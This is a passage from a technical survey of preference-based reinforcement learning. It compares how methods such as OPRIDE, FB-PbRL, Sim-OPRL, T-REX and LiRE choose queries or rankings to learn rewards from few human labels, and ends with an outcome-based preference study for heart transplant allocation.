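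They also found that on many standard offline tasks, replacing every true reward with zero or a constant gave a policy at least as good as the true rewards did. Without a useful reward, an offline algorithm largely imitates the log, which is enough if the log contains good behaviour. A high score on such a task is therefore poor evidence that a method has learned anything from its labels.

### Asking about value instead of reward

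Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that looking for uncertain rewards wastes questions. In their example, the agent has four actions. Two end the episode at once and have uncertain rewards, anywhere between −1 and 1. The other two earn nothing immediately but lead to states where the agent can collect a lot of reward. A method that targets uncertain rewards will have the judge compare the two actions that end the episode. The best policy takes neither of them, so the answer can't improve it.

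OPRIDE looks for uncertainty about value instead. The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Before each question, OPRIDE trains two reward models on different resamplings of the labels so far. It then trains a value function for each reward model, using a standard offline algorithm called IQL. Write V₁(A) and V₂(A) for the values that the two functions give to segment A. OPRIDE asks about the pair of recorded segments with the largest

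$$\left|\,\big(V_1(A) - V_2(A)\big) - \big(V_1(B) - V_2(B)\big)\,\right|$$

Suppose V₁ gives A a value of 8 and B a value of 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 6. The score is |(8 − 4) − (3 − 6)| = 7. The two functions disagree about which segment is better, so the answer will be evidence against one of them. Now suppose V₁ values another pair at 9 and 8, and V₂ values it at 3 and 2. The functions differ by 6 on each segment, but both prefer the first by 1, so the score is zero. A comparison can't reveal the overall level of value, so asking about this pair would achieve little.

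Finding the best policy can take fewer labels than learning the whole reward because many different rewards lead to the same best policy. For example, a person judging a robot arm may have complicated views about different ways of dropping a hammer, but these views don't matter if the arm never drops it. In mathematical terms, Yang, Hu and colleagues note that the set of possible best value functions is often much less complex than the set of possible rewards.

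Their formal guarantee doesn't prove that saving, however, because the complexity that appears in it belongs to the return functions (which give the total reward of a trajectory). With N for the size of the record, K for the number of labels, d for that complexity and γ for the discount factor, the policy's shortfall is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_1}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa d}{K(1-\gamma)}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_2}{N(1-\gamma)}}$$

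leaving out logarithms. C₁ and C₂ measure how poorly the record covers the behaviour of a good policy, and κ again reflects how hard it is to infer a reward difference from a label. Only the middle term shrinks as the judge answers more questions. The other two depend on the record, and no number of labels will reduce them.

### A lower discount where values are uncertain

A reward model trained on only a few labels will be wrong in places, and a policy trained on that model may learn to exploit its errors. To guard against this over-optimisation, OPRIDE changes the discount factor.

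The value of an action is the reward it earns now plus γ times the value of the next state. With the usual γ of 0.99, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its worth, while with γ = 0.7 it keeps about 3%. Once all the labels are in, OPRIDE compares its value estimates for each recorded step. For the 30% of steps in each training batch on which the estimates vary most, it uses 0.7, and for the rest it uses 0.99. Suppose a step earns 1 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 50. Its own value comes to 50.5 with the usual discount and 36 with the lower one. The policy is therefore less attracted to steps whose promised future is doubtful. (This works because rewards in OPRIDE's setting lie between 0 and 1. If future values were negative, a lower discount would make a step look better.)

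The rule needs no extra labels, but it needs tuning. On a task where a robot arm picks an object out of a bin, the score was 93 with γ = 0.7, 75 with 0.9 and 72 with 0.5. Applying the lower discount to 10% of steps instead of 30% cut the score to 71, and applying it to 50% cut it to 73. Other tasks were less sensitive to these settings. The published settings are the ones that did best in these tests, which engineers who have only preference labels can't run because they measure the true reward.

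### Results with ten labels

In the main experiments, every method received ten labels per task. Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as hammering a nail or closing a door, and in AntMaze a simulated four-legged robot walks to a goal in a maze. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. The table averages the per-task results that Yang, Hu and colleagues report. Information Directed Reward Learning is a 2021 method that picks questions to identify the best policy.

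| Method | Choice of queries | Meta-World (24 tasks) | AntMaze (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRL | Partly by reward disagreement | 33 | 27 |
| Preference Transformer | Random | 36 | 50 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | Information about the best policy | 53 | 53 |
| OPRIDE | Disagreement about value differences | 61 | 57 |

OPRIDE did best or tied for best on 19 of the 24 Meta-World tasks. OPRL scored low partly because of the comparison's setup, in which it chose only three of its ten queries by disagreement.

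Ablations, which remove one component at a time, give a fairer test of the query rule. On seven Meta-World tasks, the average score with random queries rose from 46 to 58 when the researchers added the lower discount. Choosing queries by reward disagreement, with the discount rule still in place, gave 57, and choosing them by value differences gave 83. The gain was largest on two tasks. When the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, the score was 14 with random queries, 10 with reward disagreement and 79 with value differences. When it had to sweep an object across a table, the scores were 29, 18 and 79.

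The evidence for changing the discount instead of penalising doubtful rewards is weaker. Yang, Hu and colleagues report that changing the discount performed far better. But their scores for penalised rewards are identical to those they give elsewhere for a method that also used random queries, so the better choice of queries could explain much of the gap.

Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, enough to pick one reward function out of 1,024, so most of the information used to train the arm must come from the recorded behaviour. Each Meta-World record held 1,000 trajectories. Fifty came from a scripted policy for the task with some noise added, and the other 950 came from a version that acted at random most of the time. The ten labels added almost nothing on pushing an object to a target, where OPRIDE scored 59 and the same offline algorithm scored 58 with no labels and a reward of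 zero everywhere. The labels raised the score from 29 to 79 on sweeping and from 8 to 59 on pushing a coffee cup.

More labels helped up to a point. On the hammering task, the score was 50 with 10 labels, 76 with 20, 79 with 30 and 80 with 100.

In another test, fifteen experienced human players each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE had the highest score on all five. On Breakout it scored 257, and the next best method scored 154.

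### What happens between the questions

OPRIDE is a two-phase method, but it can't give a judge all ten questions at once because it has to retrain its value functions after each answer. The number of training steps grows with each question, from 10,000 for the first to 100,000 for the tenth. The value functions estimate how well an agent could do under each candidate reward, which is a large part of the work of training a policy.

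The saving in labels comes from computing provisional policies during elicitation, and the judge may have to wait for this computation. A complete run takes about an hour on one graphics card, although answering ten questions about short clips would take less than a minute. An interleaved method also computes provisional policies during elicitation, but it gathers fresh behaviour as well.

### Learning representations before using labels

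Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use the record more heavily before any label comes in. Their method, FB-PbRL, starts by training two neural networks on recorded behaviour without rewards. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a list of numbers z that stands for a task. The backward network B takes a state, and in some versions an action as well. Training adjusts them until the product

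$$F(s, a, z)^\top B(s', a')$$

predicts how often an agent will reach s′ and a′ if it takes action a in state s and then pursues task z. Later visits count for less, as with rewards.

These predictions make it easy to plan for a new task. A task is specified by a vector z of a few hundred numbers. For a reward r, z is the average of B(s, a)r(s, a) over the record, and the value of an action is F(s, a, z)ᵀz. For example, if the environment is a maze with four rooms and only the top-left room earns a reward, z points in the direction that B gives to states in that room, and the policy for z takes the agent there.

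FB-PbRL uses preference labels to choose them. It averages B over the steps of each segment, which gives a vector b⁺ for the preferred segment and b⁻ for the other. It then looks for the z that minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{z^\top b^+}}{e^{z^\top b^+} + e^{z^\top b^-}}$$

summed over the labels. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features in B, with averages in place of totals. While the networks stay fixed, the loss is convex in z, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The full method then fine-tunes the networks together with z, because features learned without any task in mind may not separate good segments from bad ones very well.

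In the main experiments, a scripted teacher labelled 2,000 random pairs of recordings per task. The recordings came from agents that explored without a reward, so they contained little skilled behaviour. On four tasks with a two-legged walker, FB-PbRL averaged 763 out of a possible 1,000, while OPRL, the best of the five earlier methods tested, averaged 254. With a four-legged robot, FB-PbRL averaged 847 and OPRL averaged 631.

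Most of the improvement on the walker seems to come from the pre-training. A variant with the same pre-trained networks but an ordinary reward model averaged 601 on the walker and 714 on the four-legged robot. Replacing the reward model with the search for z added less than pre-training did on the walker, but it accounted for somewhat more than half of the total gain on the four-legged robot.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues then cut the number of labelled pairs from 2,000 to 200, which lowered performance on the four-legged robot by only about 10%. They also used two existing sets of human labels. With 100 pairs for a robot hand that turns a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70 on one record and 89 on another, while an earlier method called DPPO scored 76 and 75. With 200 pairs for a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and the best alternative 70%. These differences are within the noise,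 so the large advantage seen with a scripted teacher has not yet appeared with human labels.

OPRIDE used ten labels and FB-PbRL used 200, but the tasks differ, and OPRIDE's records included runs by a policy written for the task. The counts therefore don't show that OPRIDE needs a twentieth of the labels.

FB-PbRL also fits the two-phase pattern more strictly. Its pairs don't depend on earlier answers, so people can label them all in one sitting, even before pre-training starts. Pre-training takes about 20 hours and fine-tuning about 10, but engineers can use one set of pre-trained networks for every task with the same robot. A new task needs new labels and more fine-tuning, but no new experience.

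### Fitting a policy without a separate reward

Other methods go from labels to a policy without a separate reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, use the reward that a value function already implies. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) for the value of the state that follows. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward must be

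$$r(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The method puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula wherever a reward would normally go. The labels then train Q directly, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high Q. This leaves one fewer network to fit and no separate reward model that can go wrong before the policy starts to train.

Contrastive preference learning, a later method, assumes that people judge segments by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. The variant of REGIME that compares single actions rests on a similar assumption. DPPO trains the policy to score preferred segments above rejected ones.

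The evidence on whether these methods save labels is mixed. Yang, Hu and colleagues compared several methods on ten Meta-World tasks with ten labels each. Inverse Preference Learning averaged 56 and contrastive preference learning 57. Preference Transformer, which fits a reward model first, averaged 31, while OPRIDE, which also fits one but chooses its queries more carefully, averaged 67. Yang, Hsu and colleagues used 2,000 labels and found that DPPO did slightly worse than OPRL on the walker and much worse on the four-legged robot, scoring 309 against 631. Removing the reward model can help when labels are very scarce, but choosing queries well appears to help more.

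These methods also give up some reusability, since a value function, like the advantage function in REGIME's variant, is tied to the environment's dynamics.

### What the record leaves out

Choosing questions well can't make up for behaviour missing from the record. Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on a maze with four rooms, where the goal was to reach the centre of a given room. With 2,000 labels, it scored 927 for the top-left room, where the agent started, and 6 for the bottom-right room. The exploring agent that produced the record had rarely gone to the bottom-right room, so the labels contained little information about it and there was little data for the networks to learn how to reach it.

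Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, put a figure on this dependence. They consider a record in which each trajectory has one label for the whole run. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often the record contains it at the same step. To come within ε of the best policy, their algorithm needs of order

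$$\frac{H^4 C}{\epsilon^2}$$

labelled trajectories of H steps each, when each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the best policy relies on an action that the record shows a tenth as often, the bound is ten times higher than for a record with perfect coverage.

The result first assumes that each label is a numerical score. In this case, Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor H⁴/ε² in the worst case, even when the dynamics are deterministic and C is at most 2. Their guarantee for preference labels depends on H and C in the same way, with an extra constant from the preference model. Longer tasks are harder because each label covers more steps. But the maximum total reward also grows with H, so if the acceptable shortfall is a fixed fraction of that maximum, doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of trajectories by four instead of 16.

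### Generating behaviour with a learned simulator

A simulator can generate segments that the record doesn't contain, such as a car leaving the road at a bend where every recorded driver stayed on it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed ReQueST to take advantage of this. It searches its learned simulator for trajectories with one of four properties:

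- The reward models disagree about them, so labels are likely to change the models.
- The predicted reward is very high, which may expose behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good.
- The predicted reward is very low, which gives the model more examples of unsafe behaviour.
- They are unlike anything labelled so far.

For each property, ReQueST maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how strongly trajectory τ has the property, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the simulator, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The judge labels every step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. Each query is therefore one step, so ReQueST's query counts can't be compared directly with counts of pairs.

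Reddy and colleagues used simulated judges throughout. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. It started in the corner away from the trap during training and in the trap's corner during the final test. The reward model learned with ReQueST detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real trajectories failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the test to produce such a difference, since an agent starting far from the trap would rarely encounter it.

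A second comparison, more informative about labels, used a baseline with the same simulator but randomly drawn trajectories. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline on the map and on a digit-recognition task, and its agent drove better in a car-racing game. Its choice of trajectories reduced the number of labels needed, in addition to the real steps and accidents avoided by using the simulator.

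### Using the planner's own candidates

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) get their simulated trajectories as a by-product of planning. Their agent first explores, at random or with a bonus for unfamiliar states, and learns a model of the dynamics. To choose an action, it samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores them with the current reward model. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.

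The early rounds produce varied trajectories, and the last round produces those the agent currently rates highest. The method saves some from every round, because two trajectories from the last round might look almost the same to a person. The judge then compares the pairs with the highest information gain. If the reward model has a serious mistake, the highest-rated trajectories will tend to show it, and the judge can correct it quickly.

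This is an interleaved method, since the agent acts in the real environment and updates its reward model as it goes. The saving Liu and colleagues report over earlier interleaved methods is in environment steps, not labels. The agent can also reuse the learned dynamics for different users. If ten users want the same robot to behave in ten different ways, the robot can explore once and then learn ten reward models.

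Their method can also generate its first labels automatically. Given a few imperfect demonstrations, it trains a policy to imitate them and runs that policy in the simulator with varying amounts of random noise. It assumes a run with less noise is better than one with more, and uses these comparisons to train the reward model before the first human query.

Liu and colleagues argue that ReQueST requires more human effort because it needs a label for every step of a trajectory. At the speeds Kazantzidis and colleagues measured in their car-racing study, labelling a 50-step trajectory would take 83 seconds, while comparing two segments would take about seven. But the 83 seconds would produce 50 labels instead of one, so labelling every step isn't necessarily less efficient.

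### Counting labels with Sim-OPRL

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured directly how many labels simulated questions can save. Their method, Sim-OPRL, never acts in the real environment. It learns several models of the dynamics from a record, and several reward models from the labels so far. Choosing a question then takes three steps:

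1. For each reward model, train a policy inside the learned dynamics, with a penalty for entering states where the dynamics models disagree.
2. Run these policies in the simulator. Each one is the best policy according to some reward that fits the labels.
3. Ask about the two trajectories, from different policies, on which the reward models disagree most about the likely answer.

The approach is optimistic about rewards, since any policy that might be the best is worth asking about. It is pessimistic about dynamics, since a question about a region the simulator models poorly will probably be wasted. Like OPRIDE, it focuses on finding the best policy and does a lot of policy computation between questions.

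The table gives the average number of labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for PbOP, the algorithm from *Human-in-the-loop*, which collects labels on trajectories from the real environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | PbOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
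| Grid maze | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Asking about simulated behaviour took about a quarter fewer labels than asking about the most uncertain recorded pairs on the two mazes, and about two thirds fewer on the sepsis task. Records of sepsis treatment contain many poor outcomes, and comparing two poor outcomes does little to identify the best treatment. Simulation also has a practical advantage for hospitals, because doctors can judge invented patients without seeing anyone's medical records.

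PbOP needed even fewer labels on every task except the toy problem, where it tied. It could act in the real environment and improve its estimate of the dynamics while it learned the reward. On the sepsis task, this cut the number of labels from 225 to 75. Asking about fresh behaviour would be the better choice where trying it out is easy, as in a video game. With real patients, the 150 extra labels are worth collecting to avoid experiments.

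### When the simulator is wrong

If a person prefers one simulated drive to another, that label is true of those two drives even if the simulator is inaccurate. But the question may be wasted if neither drive could happen, and the final policy may rely on a move that fails in the real world.

Liu and colleagues' agent limits the damage by carrying out only the first action of each plan, then replanning from the state it has actually reached, which stops errors from building up over a long plan. ReQueST can raise λ to keep its trajectories realistic. Allowing impossible jumps helped on the map task because the simulated judge could label any position, but on the racing game ReQueST did best when every trajectory obeyed the learned dynamics. People would probably need that restriction more often than a program does, since they have to make sense of what they see.

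Sim-OPRL relies on its penalty for uncertain dynamics. In the toy problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the penalty from either the simulated questions or the training of the final policy.

A poor simulator also raises the number of labels. Let ε_T be the shortfall that the agent would have even if it knew the true reward, simply because its model of the dynamics is imperfect. To bring the total shortfall down to ε, Sim-OPRL needs a number of labels of order

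$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

Suppose the target is a shortfall of 20 points. If the dynamics account for 5 of them, the denominator is 15², or 225. If they account for 15, it is 5², or 25, and the agent needs nine times as many labels. Once they account for all 20, the guarantee no longer holds for any number of labels, and the engineers need a better record. In experiments on the toy problem, the agent likewise needed fewer labels as the record grew. Records of near-optimal behaviour also reduced the number, but a record of only optimal behaviour made learning harder because it gave the judge too little variety to compare.

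## Rankings of several behaviours in place of pairs

In most of the methods described so far, a judge compares two behaviours at a time. A judge could instead rank eight behaviours, which gives the order of all 28 pairs among them. Ranking eight behaviours takes longer than comparing two, so counting the ranking as a single query would understate the human effort.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all K segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the end. Write σ₁ for the segment in first place, σ₂ for the one in second place, and R for a segment's total reward. The probability of the whole ranking is

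$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\sigma_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R(\sigma_j)}}$$

With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability.

Suppose segments A, B and C have modelled totals of 3, 2 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 0.67 and then prefers B to C with probability 0.73, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.49.

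Engineers can also split a ranking into its pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each one. For the order A, B, C, the loss is 0.72 for the full ranking and 0.75 for the three pairs combined. For the reverse order, the losses are 3.72 and 4.75. Splitting overstates how unlikely the reverse order is because it treats three related comparisons as independent.

### What a ranking of eight contains

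A ranking of eight segments gives an answer for each of their 28 pairs, but these answers are not independent. If a judge puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Twenty-eight independent yes-or-no answers could carry up to 28 bits of information. Eight segments have only 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits.

Sorting also takes fewer than 28 comparisons. In merge sort, the judge first compares the segments in pairs, which takes four comparisons. Merging the pairs into two lists of four takes up to three comparisons per list, and merging those lists takes up to seven. The total is at most 4 + 6 + 7 = 17.

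Seventeen separate pairs could provide up to 17 bits, slightly more than the ranking. By this measure, ranking a list saves effort only if it takes the judge less time than answering the comparisons one at a time. At four seconds per comparison, typical of the short clips in the 2017 experiments, merge sort would take up to 68 seconds.

Asking only for the best of the eight would be quicker, but it gives up the advantage of a longer list. Saha and Gopalan's *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies how many questions it takes to find a nearly best item among n. When the judge names only the winner, the worst-case number is the same for lists of any size, including pairs. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of m when the judge ranks the top m items. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about winner-only answers when the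 goal is to rank all n items.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar difference in simulated driving and lunar landing. After 25 queries, ranking three options had taught the reward as well as picking the best of five.

### Bounds for longer lists

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared fitting a reward to full rankings, using the Plackett-Luce model, with splitting each ranking into pairs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With n rankings, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under both methods. Their error bound for the full fit also grows with K², where K is the length of each list, while the bound for split pairs does not. They attribute this difference to a loose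 proof, because the full fit has the smaller variance when n is large. The full fit also had the smaller error in their simulations, by a wider margin with lists of nine than with lists of four.

Neither bound improves with K, so neither proves that a long list is worth more than a pair. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, supplied such a proof for problems with a single decision and no dynamics to learn. If every list has K items, their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after a number of rankings of order

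$$\frac{d^2}{K\epsilon^2}$$

where d is again the number of features. This holds when the number of rankings is large, and it leaves out constants and logarithms.

Going from pairs to lists of eight therefore divides the number of rankings by four. But if the judge builds each list by merge sort, it can take up to 17 comparisons instead of one, so the total can rise about fourfold. Lee, Yi and Oh also prove a lower bound of order d²/(K²ε²), which leaves room for a better algorithm that would divide the number of rankings by 16. Even then, merge sort could take 17/16 as many comparisons as using pairs, which is roughly break-even. A judge who can rank eight items directly, without comparing them two at a time, would do much better.

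The gain also depends on which lists the judge sees. The algorithm of Lee, Yi and Oh starts with the most informative pair and adds items one at a time, as long as the list's average uncertainty does not fall. Like REGIME, it gives a pair of items more weight if their features differ in a direction that earlier lists covered poorly. It also multiplies this weight by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is 0.25 when the predicted rewards are equal and about 0.007 when they differ by 5. This makes it less likely to choose comparisons with predictable answers, but it needs earlier answers to make the predictions.

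In a simulation with lists of five behaviours, 200 lists chosen this way left a shortfall of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for random lists. Both figures are for the version that splits rankings into pairs, which did better than the full fit. The full fit has to approximate an average over possible rankings when choosing a list.

Scoring every possible list is impractical, since 100 items form about 186 billion lists of eight. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) therefore uses a randomised optimisation method to find informative lists.

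### T-REX: a reward from ranked demonstrations

T-REX, an early two-phase method, learns from whole recorded episodes ranked from worst to best. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tested it on eight Atari games, with 12 episodes for each. The episodes came from an agent at successive stages of training on the true score, and the researchers ranked them by that score.

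For most games, T-REX drew 6,000 pairs of shorter clips from these episodes. It labelled the clip from the higher-ranked episode as better, although a poor episode can contain a good stretch. It fitted a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and then trained a new agent on the learned reward.

The new agent beat the best recorded episode in seven of the eight games. It scored 221 on Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, and zero on Hero.

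The 6,000 training pairs contain very little judgement because they come from a ranking of 12 episodes, which holds at most 29 bits of information. A person could produce that ranking with at most 33 comparisons. The interleaved system of 2017 used 5,500 labels per game, but it had no recordings to start from. T-REX's recordings showed an agent improving at the game, and producing them required the true score. With recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

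Brown and colleagues also replaced the true rankings with human judgements. Online workers compared two episodes at a time, and the most common of six answers was used for each pair. If they covered all 66 pairs, the "12 ranked demonstrations" took 396 judgements per game. The combined answers agreed with the true score on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

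Later work required even less ranking by people. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) produces the ranking by adding noise, without asking anyone for preferences. *TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX loss to offline reinforcement learning and needs a ranking of only some of the recorded trajectories.

### LiRE: building a list one comparison at a time

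Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used ordinary queries about two segments to build a ranked list. They counted every comparison as a label, so the label counts for their two-phase method, LiRE, include the comparisons used to sort the list.

LiRE builds a ranked list of recorded segments. A judge compares the first two, and LiRE inserts each later segment by binary search. The judge compares the new segment with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is clear. If the judge calls a tie, LiRE adds the segment to the group at that level. After 100 labels, LiRE starts a new list. In the main experiments, each list held about 47 segments and implied about 1,100 pairs, and LiRE fitted its reward model to all of them.

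Each question depends on the previous answer but, unlike in OPRIDE, choosing it requires no training. Many labellers still can't work on one list at once, but several could build separate lists at the same time.

A scripted teacher answered the queries for eight simulated robot-arm tasks. With 500 labels, LiRE succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a standard method using independent pairs. With 1,000 labels, the figures were 83% and 44%.

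These comparisons combine two changes, because LiRE also replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes all rewards positive and models the probability that A is preferred to B as R(A)/(R(A) + R(B)), where R is a behaviour's total reward. Totals of 30 and 20 give a probability of 0.6. This linear score stretches differences between high rewards. Methods that use independent pairs can adopt it too. The table separates the effects of the two changes, using average success rates on three of the tasks with 500 labels.

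| Source of training pairs | Exponential score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 37% | 53% |
| Ranked lists | 49% | 75% |

With an equal number of labels, lists added 12 points with the ordinary score and 23 with the linear one, even though an information count gives lists no advantage. Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to second-order preferences, meaning information about how strongly a judge prefers one segment to another. If C beats B and B beats A, then C's lead over A should be larger than its lead over B. Independent pairs rarely share a segment, so they provide little information about such differences.

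Longer lists generally helped, even though they covered fewer segments for the same number of labels. With the linear score, success on a lever-pulling task rose from 70% with independent pairs to 96% with five lists of 100 labels each, and to 99% with a single list of 500 labels. In most cases, fitting pairs drawn from the lists worked better than fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood.

Sorting can turn one wrong answer into several wrong pairs. Suppose the judge is inserting a new segment into a ranked list of seven, and the new segment is better than all of them. If the judge wrongly ranks it below the middle segment and then answers correctly, it ends up below four segments that it should have beaten. LiRE still performed well with random errors. On lever-pulling, it did better with 30% of answers flipped than independent pairs did with none flipped.

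### Rankings while the agent trains

Rankings don't require separation. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses them in an interleaved method called SeqRank. One version compares each new segment with the previous one, and the other compares it with the best segment so far. If A has already beaten B and C, and D now beats A, that single answer ranks D above all three.

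When segments arrive in random order, comparing each new segment with the previous one yields about 1.4 pairs per label on average, and comparing it with the best so far yields about 2. With the same number of labels, comparing with the best improved average reward by 29% on simulated movement tasks and success by 25% on robot-arm tasks over independent pairs. A four-legged robot trained with 1,000 labels scored 729, compared with 354 using independent pairs.

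Separation therefore can't explain this gain. Choi and colleagues ran both LiRE and the first version of SeqRank on fixed recordings, and LiRE won by 75% to 62% when both had 500 labels and a linear score. The difference comes from how the two methods build lists, so it doesn't show when labelling should stop.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), a more recent interleaved study, found no consistent gain from rankings. GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that accepts images and text, compared or ranked still images of a simulated robot arm. Each run made 728 calls to the model, and the table shows the average success rate over five runs. The rankings use the Plackett-Luce loss.

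| Images per call | Implied pairs per call | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 4 | 6 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 5 | 10 | 81% | 54% | 26% |

Rankings that implied ten pairs per call did no better overall than a single pair per call. The runs varied widely, with standard errors of up to about 20 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. Splitting the rankings into pairs also made no statistically significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

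They also tried cutting the calls to 182 on the drawer task, with three images in each. Success averaged 49%, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 85%, compared with 89% for 728 pairs. The judge ranks each list in one call but has more images to process than with a pair, so the number of calls doesn't measure its work exactly.

Interleaving labelling with training could also make a long list less useful. As the agent improves, most of its new segments will belong near the top, and the reward model will learn little from comparing them with old failures in the middle of the list. Comparing each new segment with the best one so far avoids many of these easy comparisons. A fixed dataset with a wide range of behaviour avoids the problem because LiRE can draw both good and bad segments from it throughout labelling.

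### How quickly and accurately people rank

People can hold only a few items in mind at once. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, which would rule out ranking eight video clips directly. Building a ranked list from separate comparisons avoids this limit, but it may take longer than a direct ranking.

The evidence from human labellers for list-building is promising but limited. In a test of LiRE, one of its authors gave 200 labels with each of three methods for a button-pressing task. With the linear score, the trained robot succeeded 91% of the time with LiRE, 74% with SeqRank and 43% with independent pairs. Because the labeller also designed the test, other people might not get the same results.

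Hwang and colleagues asked 35 participants to rate their satisfaction with each method from one to five. Independent pairs scored 2.20, comparisons with the previous segment 3.00, and comparisons with the best segment so far 3.93. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new segment with their favourite.

The main results of both studies are measured in answers, not minutes, so they don't establish how much time ranking a list saves. The workers who judged episodes for T-REX saw only pairs, so their error rates can't show how accurately people would rank a whole list. A direct test would have the same people rank lists and compare pairs from the same recordings, and would measure their time, their errors and the quality of the agent trained on each set of answers.

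## Learning how people weigh outcomes before optimising a heart transplant policy

People can compare the results that a policy would produce over a year instead of judging its behaviour, so researchers don't need to gather trajectories before asking questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, did this for the rules that determine which patient in the United States receives a donated heart. They learned how 26 people weigh six results of the system and averaged the weights before optimising a policy.

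### Comparing outcomes instead of patients

The current US policy sorts adult candidates into six levels of urgency. These levels, combined with blood type and distance from the donor, make 68 priority tiers, and within a tier the candidate who has waited longest comes first. A possible replacement, called continuous distribution, would score each candidate by a weighted sum of attributes such as urgency and distance. Lung allocation already uses such a score, approved in March 2023 according to the review *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*.

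The weights in such a score can come from people's judgments. For continuous distribution, members of the public compare two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which should matter more in ranking candidates. Freedman, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values*, had people compare patient profiles and turned the answers into weights for a program that matches kidney donors with patients.

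Zilberstein and colleagues object that these questions confuse means with ends. *FutureMatch* (Dickerson and Sandholm, 2015) drew this distinction for optimising kidney exchange, and they apply it to the questions themselves. Which patient should get a heart is a decision about means, while the ends are results such as years of life gained or deaths on the waiting list.

*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, gives an example in which outcomes are easier to compare than the decisions that lead to them. Two patients, one with blood type AB and one with type O, are waiting when a type O heart arrives. Both could use it, and the AB patient would benefit slightly more. The next heart is type A, which only the AB patient can accept. Giving the first heart to the AB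 patient wastes the second and produces a total benefit of 10, while giving it to the type O patient produces 19. A person asked to choose between the patients can't answer well without a forecast of future donors, but anyone can choose between total benefits of 10 and 19.

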